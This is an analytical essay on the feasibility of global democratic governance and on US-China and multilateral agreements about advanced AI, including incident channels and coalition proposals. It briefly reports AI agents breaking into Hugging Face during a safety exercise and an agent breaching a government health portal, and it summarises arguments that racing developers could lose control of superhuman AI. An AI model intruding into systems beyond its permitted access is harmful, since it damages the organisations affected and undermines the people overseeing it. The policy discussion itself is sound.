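The agreements on smallpox, nuclear arms and the ozone layer did not need to be democratic, so it mattered little how each government chose its delegates. Their selection would matter far more in an authority that answers to the world's citizens, because most of them live under rulers they cannot remove. Many political scientists doubt that global democracy could exist even without that difficulty.

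### Is global democracy possible?

There is no global democracy to study, so in his 2011 article Koenig-Archibugi counts something unobserved as possible unless it would violate a necessary condition that research supports. A condition can be helpful without being necessary. Wealth may help democracies last, but one poor country becoming a democracy would show that wealth is not necessary.

Koenig-Archibugi finds evidence against sceptics' claims that democracy needs a shared culture, wealth, rough economic equality or a small population, all of which the world lacks. A study of 166 countries found no link between democracy and ethnic, linguistic or religious diversity, after accounting for income and other factors. Democracies have emerged at almost every level of income, although poor ones fail more often. In the 1990s, Brazil and South Africa were democracies with Gini coefficients of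 about 59, compared with 64 for the whole world, on a scale where 100 means one person has everything. Larger countries are slightly more democratic than smaller ones on most measures.

His best example is India, which became a democracy although it was poor, huge and divided by language and caste. V-Dem now classes India as an electoral autocracy, so it is weaker evidence that such a democracy can last. But by then India had held competitive elections for more than sixty years, which is enough to show that such a democracy is possible.

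Democracy seems to need some central power, since somebody has to protect voters and carry out decisions, but Koenig-Archibugi argues it needs less than a full state has. Before the Civil War, the US federal government had no monopoly of armed force, and the European Union gets its members to follow its laws without an army. Even that level of central power is much more than the world has today.

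Realists, who think states compete for power because no higher authority governs them, doubt that a world authority could gain this power peacefully. They think states unite only through conquest or against a common enemy, and a world state would have no outside enemy. Koenig-Archibugi offers the European Parliament as a counterexample. It had little power when it began in 1952, but governments later gave it real power over laws and budgets, largely because they worried that European decisions were escaping democratic control. He concludes that global democracy is unlikely but not impossible.

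This test is easy to pass, and it leaves out the condition that matters most here, whether the governments handing over power must already be democracies. The governments that strengthened the European Parliament were all democracies, and a dictator has no reason to worry about his parliament losing control over decisions.

India is perhaps the nearest case of autocrats joining a democratic union. In 1947 more than 500 hereditary princes ruled about two-fifths of the land in British India. Nearly all joined India or Pakistan within two years, and those who chose India joined in return for pensions and privileges that its constitution guaranteed. They had little choice, because Britain was withdrawing its protection, and the Indian army took over Hyderabad when its ruler held out. In 1971 India's parliament amended the constitution to abolish the pensions. A ruler with nuclear weapons could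 refuse such a deal, and the loss of the princes' pensions would give him a good reason to.

### A simulated world state

In his 2024 book, Koenig-Archibugi asks how long a world democracy would last. He used data on most countries over 120 years to build statistical models of how long democracies survive, with geographical, economic, cultural and social variables. His method, the lasso, is a form of regression that gives each variable a weight β and chooses the weights that minimize

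prediction error + λ × (|β₁| + |β₂| + …).

The second term penalizes large weights, and λ sets how strong the penalty is. If a variable hardly improves the predictions, its weight falls to zero and it drops out of the model. He then entered the values for the whole world, as if it were one very large and varied country.

In *A Democratic Global Polity is More Feasible and Desirable than Many Think*, Koenig-Archibugi (2025) reports that the simulated state was about as likely to stay democratic as the average country that has been democratic at some time since 1900. This is a useful answer to people who think the world's diversity and inequality would doom a global democracy. But the average includes failures such as Germany's in 1933. Other democracies survived to fight Hitler, whereas the failure of a world democracy might leave no democracy anywhere.

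The world also differs from every country in the data. It has almost six times as many people as India, so the simulation assumes that patterns hold far outside the observed range. Every national democracy has had neighbours, some of which helped it through trade or pressure on would-be dictators, while others armed its rebels or sponsored coups. A world state would have no neighbours, and nobody knows whether losing the help or the harm would matter more. It might also have provinces with nuclear arsenals, which no democracy in the data had. Finally, the simulation starts with a state that is already democratic, so it cannot show how a world state would fare if many of its members were autocracies.

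There is less evidence about governments' motives. According to Democracy Without Borders' *Book review*, Koenig-Archibugi argues that states have already transferred considerable legal authority to international organizations, so a critical mass of them would probably succeed in creating a universal republic if they tried. This argument doesn't address whether they would want to. Autocracies have mostly given authority to bodies that protect their rule or deal with a narrow subject, so their record does not suggest that they would give it to an elected parliament.

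Koenig-Archibugi rules out uniting states by force, because nine states have nuclear weapons and the world has 27 million soldiers and paramilitaries on active duty. States would have to unite voluntarily, and the political conditions would have to be right in many countries at once, which he calls unlikely. The United States, Australia and the European Union were formed voluntarily, but their founding members already had elected legislatures.

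### What people say they want

A ruler might find it harder to refuse a world government that his people wanted. *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?* (Ghassim and Pauli, 2024) reports a survey of more than 42,000 people in 17 countries, conducted between 2017 and 2021. Each person read one randomly chosen description of a world government. Some descriptions gave no further details, while others said it would be democratic, would deal only with global issues such as climate change and peace, or both. Because the choice was random, differences in support should reflect the wording rather than the people.

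When Ghassim and Pauli weighted each country equally, 52 per cent of people rejected a world government that was not described further, but 69 per cent supported one described as democratic and limited to global issues. The table shows support for the democratic, limited version in four countries.

| Country | Support | Strong support |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 82% | 25% |
| China | 71% | 6% |
| Russia | 56% | 14% |
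| United States | 45% | 12% |

The United States was the only country of the 17 where a majority opposed the fuller version. Average support was 74 per cent in countries that Freedom House, an American organization, rated partly free or not free, and 64 per cent in free ones. The less free countries also tended to be poorer, and 17 countries are too few to separate the effects of freedom and wealth reliably. When Ghassim and Pauli accounted for population, wealth and power, people in less free countries were more favourable to a world government whose form was not described, but the results for the democratic version were inconsistent. It is therefore unclear whether people without a vote see a world government as a way to get one.

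Some respondents may have hidden their opinions. Ghassim and Pauli asked people directly and kept their answers anonymous, but not everyone in China or Egypt would trust a promise of anonymity. A list experiment gives more protection because respondents report how many statements they agree with, without saying which. Half the respondents see four harmless statements, and the other half see the same four plus a sensitive one. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.6, about 60 per cent agree with the sensitive statement. In a 2024 study, Erin Baggott Carter and colleagues used this method in China and measured support for the Communist Party at between 50 and 70 per cent, compared with over 90 per cent under direct questioning.

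Fear could have biased the answers about world government in either direction. A person in Beijing might think it risky to endorse free elections, or safest to agree with anything called democratic, since the Chinese government calls its own system a democracy. The survey described a democratic world government as one with "free and fair elections or other ways of citizen participation", and a one-party state can claim to offer the second.

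Answering a survey also commits people to nothing, and the question did not mention taxes or the chance that other countries would outvote their own. Democracy Without Borders notes that support is much lower when a question mentions giving up national independence, and Koenig-Archibugi accepts that supporting the idea in a survey is not the same as campaigning or voting for it. In China, more than half of the supporters were only "somewhat" in favour, so many of them might change their minds.

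Even firm opinions would have limited influence on a ruler who depends on generals or party officials instead of voters. Public anger sometimes moves such rulers. China dropped its strict COVID-19 controls within weeks of street protests in late 2022, although the controls were also failing and expensive. But people are unlikely to protest in the streets for a world parliament, and a ruler who learned that 82 per cent of his people wanted an elected government above his own might see that as a reason to reject it. Senators in the United States, where most people oppose the idea, would have to take public opinion into account.

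### Who would fill the seats

If some autocracies joined anyway, the authority would need a rule for filling their seats. The simplest is to let governments appoint members. National parliaments chose the members of the European Parliament until 1979, but voters had elected those parliaments. An autocrat's appointee depends on the autocrat, even in a supposedly independent post. In 2018 the president of Interpol, which passes police requests between countries, disappeared on a trip home to China, where he was also a deputy minister. China later jailed him for bribery.

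Another rule is to leave the seats of autocracies empty. In 1974 the UN General Assembly shut out the delegates of South Africa's apartheid government, and the country took no part in the Assembly's work for twenty years. Leaving a seat empty denies a ruler influence, but it also gives the remaining members power over his people. The table shows the rough effects in an assembly with seats proportional to population, using V-Dem's classification except in the last row.

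| Rule | Seats filled by autocratic governments | US share of filled seats | India's share of filled seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every government appoints members | 74% | 4% | 17% |
| Autocracies' seats stay empty | None | 15% | None |
| The same, but India counts as a democracy | None | 9% | 39% |

Leaving the seats empty would almost quadruple the American share, and the decision on whether India's elections were free would affect every other member. Whoever made such decisions would therefore have enormous power, and governments would fight over who made them.

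The authority could instead admit a population only after it has freely elected its representatives, which is Koenig-Archibugi's condition for joining the universal republic. This gives members a genuine mandate, but someone would still have to judge whether the elections were free, and the rule keeps out the governments least willing to hold them. Choosing members by lottery would avoid both elections and appointments, but people drawn from an autocracy would still have to return home, where their government could punish them.

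The United States had undemocratic member states for most of its history. Koenig-Archibugi cites research that classes the South as a restricted democracy or an oligarchy until the Voting Rights Act of 1965. In the first half of the twentieth century, southern states kept most Black citizens from voting, but those citizens still counted in full when Congress allotted seats in the House of Representatives, which gave white southern politicians extra seats. The Constitution required Congress to reduce the representation of states that denied men the vote, but Congress never did. Southern senators also blocked federal laws against lynching.

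Federal power eventually changed the South. In Mississippi, the share of eligible Black citizens registered to vote rose from under 7 per cent in 1964 to about 60 per cent in 1967. A democratic union can therefore survive with undemocratic members and later make them more democratic. But the change took nearly a century after the Civil War and required federal officials to register voters, which no autocracy with a large army would let outsiders do.

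### Weakening an authority from inside

Entry conditions do not protect an authority from members that become undemocratic after joining. Hungary met the European Union's democratic conditions when it joined in 2004. After winning the 2010 election, Viktor Orbán's party rewrote the constitution and the electoral law, and his allies bought up much of the press. In 2020 V-Dem described Hungary as the EU's first non-democratic member.

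The EU can suspend a member's voting rights, but only after all the other governments agree that the member has seriously and persistently breached the Union's values. The European Parliament began this procedure against Hungary in 2018. Hungary and Poland, whose government faced the same procedure, promised to protect each other. Two governments that were dismantling the checks on their own power could therefore block each other's suspension, even if every other member supported it.

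Hungary could also veto decisions that required unanimity. In December 2023 it blocked 50 billion euros in aid for Ukraine, and gave way only in February 2024. The EU had more success when it withheld more than 20 billion euros of Hungary's funding in late 2022, after which Hungary passed some judicial reforms. The European Commission released about 10 billion euros the day before the December 2023 summit, where Orbán left the room so that the other leaders could agree to open membership talks with Ukraine. The Commission said it released the money because of the reforms, while critics suspected it was buying Orbán's cooperation.

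Hungary's 21 members of the European Parliament could do much less damage, because they had no veto among 720 members and did not all answer to Orbán. In 2024 Hungarian voters gave seven of those seats to Tisza, an opposition party that had become prominent only that spring. An elected assembly is therefore harder for one government to obstruct than a council of governments. But Tisza's success would also give an autocrat more reason to fear such elections.

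Majority voting removes the veto but lets governments that fear scrutiny vote together to block it. In October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, not to debate a UN report on China's treatment of the Uyghurs. Argentina, Brazil and Mexico, all democracies, abstained, so autocracies did not defeat the proposal by themselves.

A member can also misuse an international body's routine work. Interpol's constitution forbids it to take part in political cases, but it relies on requests from member governments and cannot easily check all of them. In November 2018 Thailand arrested Hakeem al-Araibi, a Bahraini footballer who had refugee status in Australia, after Bahrain obtained an Interpol notice against him. Interpol cancelled the notice within days, but Thailand held him for more than two months. A government could similarly abuse an authority that inspected laboratories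 by reporting a dissident scientist as a danger to public safety.

### A tyranny with no way out

Some critics fear the authority itself more than its members. Kant worried that a world state would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy, and the political theorist Hannah Arendt called the prospect "a forbidding nightmare of tyranny".

Ilya Somin, a law professor who supports open borders, develops this objection in an essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He argues that people living under a bad government can sometimes leave, but nobody could leave a world state. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, and the example of the West helped bring down communism in eastern Europe. A world dictatorship would have no foreign enemies or freer neighbours, and new surveillance technology could help it last.

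Somin imagines a world democracy with a 1 per cent chance of becoming a dictatorship each year. The chance of this happening within a century is 63 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). Somin gives 37 per cent, which is the chance of avoiding it, so his assumption supports a stronger conclusion than the one he draws. The assumption is open to doubt, though, because long-established democracies fail less often than new ones.

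A permanent world tyranny would also be a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, so its risk can be weighed against the risks the authority is meant to reduce. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of human extinction or irreversible collapse this century at one in six, according to *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (Jebari and Adler, 2025). Suppose, with invented numbers, that a world authority cut this to one in twenty, a reduction of about 12 percentage points. If it had a 63 per cent chance of becoming a dictatorship, and one in five such dictatorships were permanent, it would add a risk of about 13 points and do slightly more harm than good. If only one in fifty were permanent, it would add about 1 point. Whether the authority would do more good than harm therefore depends heavily on how often a world dictatorship would be permanent, which cannot be learned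 from the historical record.

Federalists reply that the authority need not have unlimited power. *New Thinking on an Old Dream*, an essay on world federation, accepts that a world state with a monopoly on nuclear weapons would be too likely to become a tyranny, but argues that a limited world government might be acceptable. Jebari and Adler describe a proposal by the political scientist Daniel Deudney to put the most dangerous weapons under control systems that require several separate authorities to agree, so that nobody could take control of the weapons by seizing one office. His proposal would not create a world state.

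Somin doubts that limits on a federal government's power last. Central governments in the United States, Canada and Australia have gained power over time, often during emergencies. An authority that dealt with engineered pandemics and nuclear war would face emergencies regularly, so the limits on its power would come under more strain than those on most governments.

A weak central government can also leave citizens' rights unprotected. Koenig-Archibugi cites an argument that southern states could violate these rights partly because the federal government had so little presence there. A global authority strong enough to secure free elections in China might also be able to threaten elections elsewhere. One too weak to threaten anyone would have to leave China's political system alone, and autocrats would find it much easier to accept.

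### A confederation of democracies or a body for everyone

A confederation of democracies would admit only states with elected governments, much like the voluntary association that Kant settled for. It would not have to decide how to represent autocracies, although a member might still become one, as Hungary did. According to Democracy Without Borders, Koenig-Archibugi objects that a confederation mainly represents governments, whereas a world parliament would also give a voice to minorities and opposition parties.

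For existential risks, the absence of some of the most dangerous states is a bigger problem. Jebari and Adler expect a world system of governance to reduce the risk of extinction partly by preventing wars and arms races between great powers. A confederation without China and Russia could not directly prevent these, and might worsen great-power rivalry if China and Russia saw it as an alliance against them.

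Somin thinks agreements among a few major powers can handle most global problems without a world government, and he cites the Montreal Protocol as an example. But he includes China among those powers, so his alternative also depends on autocracies.

States could also have both a democratic body and a universal one, much as European Union members share an elected parliament and also belong to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The universal body would not be democratic. That would matter less if it only enforced rules that outsiders could check, such as a ban on certain virus experiments, than if it could also decide who may publish research or which groups count as terrorists.

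## What governments have agreed on advanced AI

Democracies and autocracies have signed many joint statements about advanced AI, but few oblige a government to do anything. Most are at the lowest of the four levels of authority, the exchange of information. None allows a government to inspect another country's AI systems or a majority of governments to overrule a member. The most important arrangement is between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers.

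### Two texts of one agreement

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, a mismatch according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest. The talks did not continue under the next American president, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The two countries went more than two years after Geneva without official talks (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to restart them.

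The new talks began in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Days later Xi visited Washington, and each government published its own account of what the leaders had agreed. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) quotes the American account, and The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the Chinese one.

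| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |

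The White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, instead of "artificial intelligence". China's text kept the usual term, as did the state news agency Xinhua in *Urgent* (2026). The difference is probably harmless, because the White House uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, not only for systems that far surpass people. A bigger problem is that the American text does not define "incident", so the two governments could disagree about whether an event calls for a message.

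These texts do not limit what either country may build. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wanted no such limits and wrote, as Stan reports, that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

### What an incident channel needs

An incident channel is meant to stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If an American agent broke into a Chinese power company's systems, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether the US government had ordered it.

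Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's broadcaster, that both governments would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents to them. They would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and would probably need technical staff. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the threshold to involve serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, thinks both leaders should be told quickly about an incident affecting the control of nuclear weapons.

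An example with invented numbers shows why the companies' reports matter. Suppose that one in five serious AI intrusions from a rival country is deliberate and the rest are accidents. The rival's companies report promptly, so its government sends a notice after 90 per cent of accidents. It also falsely reports 30 per cent of its deliberate attacks as accidents. The chance that an intrusion was deliberate is then about 8 per cent if the victim receives a notice and about 64 per cent if it does not.

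If the companies hide most accidents, so that the government can send a notice after only 30 per cent of them, the chance of a deliberate attack is 20 per cent whether or not a notice arrives, and the victim learns nothing from the channel. The channel may even do harm, because a victim who believes the rival's companies report everything will take silence as a sign of attack.

Neither country has reporting rules that fit this purpose well. The United States has no general federal duty to report AI incidents. A California law in force since January 2026 generally gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Fifteen days is far too long to wait in a crisis between nuclear powers. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, but a model could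 behave dangerously without causing one. Chinese officials also have the same reasons to hide bad news that they had during SARS and COVID-19.

The threshold is also a compromise. A low one lets each government learn a lot about the other's AI systems and their weaknesses, which may be more than either will accept, while a high one means the two sides seldom use the channel and have little practice when they need it. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

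### What came of the November meetings

On 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). He added that Americans should have no illusions about the differences between the two countries.

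Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said on television that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The evidence for this agreement is thin. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included it. China's account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for AI to remain under human control, but does not mention military operations or a commitment by either side. Neither government has explained what counts as a major operation or how anyone would verify compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

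Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would be or when negotiations would start. The declaration the two leaders signed with Putin that day does not mention AI. According to Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), it does call the principle of state consent of "paramount importance". Under this principle, an outside authority can bind a government only if that government agrees.

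The leaders' meeting was separate from the next round of the dialogue, which the two governments had set for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unclear whether that round took place.

An earlier agreement is better documented. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. Before the Shenzhen summit, Asia Society called it the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The agreement includes no inspections, so neither side can confirm that the other is keeping it. A ruler also gives up very little by accepting it. Xi would hardly want a machine to be able to start a nuclear war without him, so a rule that requires a human decision protects his own power.

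### A panel, a proposal and a convention

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly agreed without a vote to create two bodies on non-military AI: a scientific panel and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and write reports that may inform policy but not prescribe it. The Dialogue is a forum for governments and others, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can make rules or demand information from a company, so both belong at the level of information exchange.

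The US government opposed even the UN's expert panel on AI. When the General Assembly voted on the panel's 40 members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, including China, Russia and most of America's allies. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach and said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate, although two of the experts were American.

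China says that the UN should have the central role in governing AI, a position its foreign ministry repeated in Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). In July 2025, China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang presented it as a way to coordinate rules and share technology with developing countries. When he announced it, China had not published a charter, member list or voting rules, so it was unclear how much authority the organization would have. The emphasis on sharing technology suggests that governments would join mainly for the benefits.

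The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the European Union, opened its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain, Israel and the European Union signed on the first day, and Japan, Canada and others followed. The convention takes effect after five ratifications, at least three by Council members. It then legally binds those that have ratified it to make sure their use of AI respects human rights and democratic processes, and to report regularly to one another. They do not have to admit inspectors, and the convention does not cover national defence.

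The convention's subject makes it unattractive to most autocracies, and its rules make it hard for some to join. A country that is not in the Council of Europe and did not help write the text needs the consent of every existing party to join. But Council members can sign regardless of regime type. Georgia signed on the first day, and V-Dem classed it as an electoral autocracy by the end of that year. Since the convention has no inspectors, Georgia's signature is no stronger evidence that autocracies would accept a global authority than a dictatorship's signature on the Convention against Torture.

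Democracies also disagreed about how strict the convention should be. The United States, Britain, Canada, Israel and Japan pressed for private companies to be exempt, while the European Commission wanted to include them. The final text lets each government decide whether to apply the convention's obligations to companies directly or to deal with them in some other way.

### Military AI

Since 2023 the Netherlands, South Korea and other countries have held summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM. Each produced a non-binding declaration that governments could endorse. The UN General Assembly has also adopted resolutions on military AI and on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. The Assembly passes these resolutions by majority vote, but they are only recommendations, so the majority cannot bind governments on these issues.

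| Text | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Not invited |
| UN on autonomous weapons, December 2023 (152 for, 4 against) | For | Abstained | Against |
| REAIM, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| UN on military AI, December 2024 (159 for, 2 against) | For | For | Against |
| UN committee on autonomous weapons, November 2025 (156 for, 5 against) | Against | Abstained | Against |
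| REAIM, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

Support for the summit declarations has shrunk. About 60 governments endorsed each of the first two, but only 35 of the 85 governments at A Coruña endorsed the third, among them Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments face a prisoner's dilemma, because they want responsible limits but not to restrict themselves while their adversaries go ahead.

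China's choices are hard to explain by the content of the agreements alone. China declined to endorse the Seoul declaration, which called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Two months later, Xi affirmed much the same principle with Biden. He may have preferred a direct agreement with the other leading power to a text that American allies had drafted.

China has also called for a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but its 2018 definition covered only weapons that, among other things, nobody could stop once they had started. Even a drone that chose its targets entirely on its own would be legal if someone could switch it off. The proposal would also let countries develop the banned weapons.

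### What the governments did meanwhile

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Neither government broke the September agreement, which does not cover chips. But the dialogue grew out of trade talks, so a trade dispute could easily interrupt it.

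The same week, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about an AI declaration that the United States had reportedly signed with nine other countries. The spokeswoman said nobody should draw lines by ideology or form closed groups in this field (Jiemian, *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理，不应当搞封闭排他小圈子*, 2026). China has an interest in opposing such groups because they could coordinate limits on its access to technology.

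American statements have also been inconsistent. Trump has promised guardrails with Xi while declaring that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as VOA reports. These statements are compatible if he means to accept only what he negotiates himself with another great power, and the state-consent clause he signed in Shenzhen supports that reading.

### Regime type, power and who is ahead

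Some democracies and some autocracies resist binding rules on military AI. The United States, Israel, Russia, Belarus and North Korea cast the only five votes against the autonomous weapons resolution in November 2025. By V-Dem's count, that is two of the world's 87 democracies and three of its 92 autocracies, which are similar shares. Both kinds of government have also campaigned for a binding treaty, including the democracies Austria and Mexico and the autocracies Pakistan and Cuba.

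Military power explains countries' positions on autonomous weapons better than regime type does. Countries that expect to lead in these weapons, or that already use them in war, have more to lose from a ban than countries that would mostly have to defend against them. V-Dem classes both India and Pakistan as electoral autocracies, but India, which has the stronger military, voted against the 2023 resolution, while Pakistan was among the first countries to call for a ban. The resolution was not binding, though, and some countries that supported it might hesitate to sign a treaty.

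A technological lead also seems to matter, but its effect varies. The United States is ahead in AI and now rejects global rules, while China, which is behind, supports a role for the UN. When the United States led in nuclear technology, it proposed international control through the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union refused. The difference may lie in the terms, because the Baruch Plan would have preserved the American lead, whereas a UN process on AI would do China little harm and might slow the United States down. A country that is behind can therefore be expected to support rules that restrain the leader and oppose rules that preserve the gap.

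In 2024 the United States endorsed the Seoul declaration, voted for both kinds of UN resolution and signed the European convention. By early 2026 it had reversed itself on autonomous weapons, opposed the UN panel and refused to endorse the A Coruña declaration. Neither power nor a technological lead can explain such a quick shift, since the United States was already ahead in AI in 2024. The main change in between was the president. China's record has varied less, perhaps because the same leader has been in office throughout.

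Regime type most clearly affects which subjects governments are willing to discuss. Democracies wrote a convention on AI and human rights, and most autocracies have stayed away from it. Both types of government took part in talks on accidents, nuclear weapons and scientific assessment, where no one asked how a country chooses its rulers. Even on those subjects, they have so far agreed only to share information or to state principles, with no one checking whether governments follow them. Chan thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times.

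## Whom to include, and on what terms

Governments have agreed to little on advanced AI beyond sharing information. Proposals for a stronger agreement differ over whether it should start with the democracies, the United States and China, every country at once, or a group of middle powers. The best choice depends partly on how much harm a country can do by staying out.

### When the weakest member decides the outcome

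In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett sorts global goods by how countries' efforts combine. Slowing climate change depends on total effort. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, so one country can make up for another's neglect by cutting more. Eradicating a disease depends on the country that does the least, because a virus that survives in one country can spread again from there, and more vaccination elsewhere cannot replace the missing campaign.

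If an autocracy with a tenth of the world's emissions stays out of a climate agreement, other countries can still deal with the remaining nine-tenths, but they may have to keep vaccinating forever if it stays out of a disease eradication campaign.

Advanced AI has features of both. In an example with invented numbers, five developers each carry a 3 per cent yearly risk of causing a catastrophe, and joining an agreement cuts a developer's risk to 0.5 per cent.

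| Who joins | Risk of each outsider | Chance of catastrophe in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3% | 14.1% |
| Three, and the other two carry on as before | 3% | 7.3% |
| Three, and the other two race ahead | 5% | 11.1% |
| All five | None outside | 2.5% |

If the two outsiders carry on as before, three members achieve well over half of the reduction in risk that all five could, which is close to Barrett's case of total effort. If the outsiders race, the three achieve only about a quarter of it. Once each outsider's risk passes about 6.6 per cent, the world would be safer with no agreement.

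Outsiders might race because the members' restraint gives them a chance to win, or because they fear what the members will do with their AI. But they might slow down if they were racing only to keep up. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) are pessimistic about this because even responsible developers will disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious one may determine the outcome for everybody.

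The total risk also depends on which developers join. Suppose that two large developers carry a 6 per cent risk each and three small ones carry 1 per cent each, for a combined risk of 14.3 per cent. If the three small ones join and cut their risk to 0.5 per cent each, the total falls only to 13.0 per cent. If the two large ones join instead and cut their risk to the same level, it falls to 3.9 per cent.

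### Democracies first

Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, proposed in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that democracies form an "entente". They would secure their supply of chips, deny chips to adversaries and build powerful AI first. This lead would give them military superiority, and they would share AI's benefits with countries that supported their efforts to promote democracy. He hoped that even their worst adversaries would eventually find it better to stop competing and accept the same offer.

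Amodei asks less of newcomers in his 2026 version, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He still wants to start with like-minded democracies, which would share chips, coordinate their safety rules and defend one another with AI. Other countries could join once they met the coalition's standards, and every member would keep full authority over its own affairs. But members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like those he recommends for the United States, including a ban on using fully autonomous weapons at home.

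Democracies can start quickly because they do not have to settle arguments about censorship before they agree on how to test a model. They also control something that outsiders want. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, designs four institutions with access to advanced chips as the main reason to take part:

- National regulators would assess the largest training runs.
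- An International AI Agency would harmonize the national rules and check that countries applied them.
- A Secure Chips Agreement would let a country import advanced chips only if the agency had certified its regulation.
- A partnership of the United States, its allies and their companies would carry out the largest training runs.

This plan's leverage comes from the concentrated supply of AI chips. Belfield reports that each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear exporters' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. His test for importing chips concerns safety rules, so an autocracy could pass it without changing how it chooses its rulers. Beijing would find the American-led partnership harder to accept, and Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries until its last phase.

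This leverage may not last. Belfield assumes that progress in AI will keep requiring enormous amounts of computing power, and he accepts that his proposals make much less sense if algorithms improve greatly or if developers learn to spread training over many sites. Anthropic argues that democracies still have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering it. That lead also gives China a reason to build its own chips as fast as it can.

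Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, attacked the entente in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He argued that nobody knows how to control AI much more capable than people, and that a race would probably produce such AI before anyone finds out. The winner, democratic or not, would then lose control of it. He thought the United States and China should each restrict their own companies out of self-interest, because neither government wants to lose power to a machine, and then press other countries to do the same.

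The disagreement is about whether a lead would give enough time to make AI safe. If it would, who is ahead matters a great deal, because a dictator with obedient and very capable AI might never lose power. Amodei believes developers can build AI safely, and he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise.

A variant of the entente is to get ahead first and negotiate afterwards. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, recommended this in 2024, arguing that a leader with time to spare can use some of it for safety. Rendall and colleagues object that China would have to refrain from attacking while it fell behind, and that the United States would then have to intimidate or disarm it without unacceptable losses. Washington would also have to care about safety once it was winning, and an American monopoly could help a would-be dictator in America. Spies might also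 eliminate the lead by stealing the technology.

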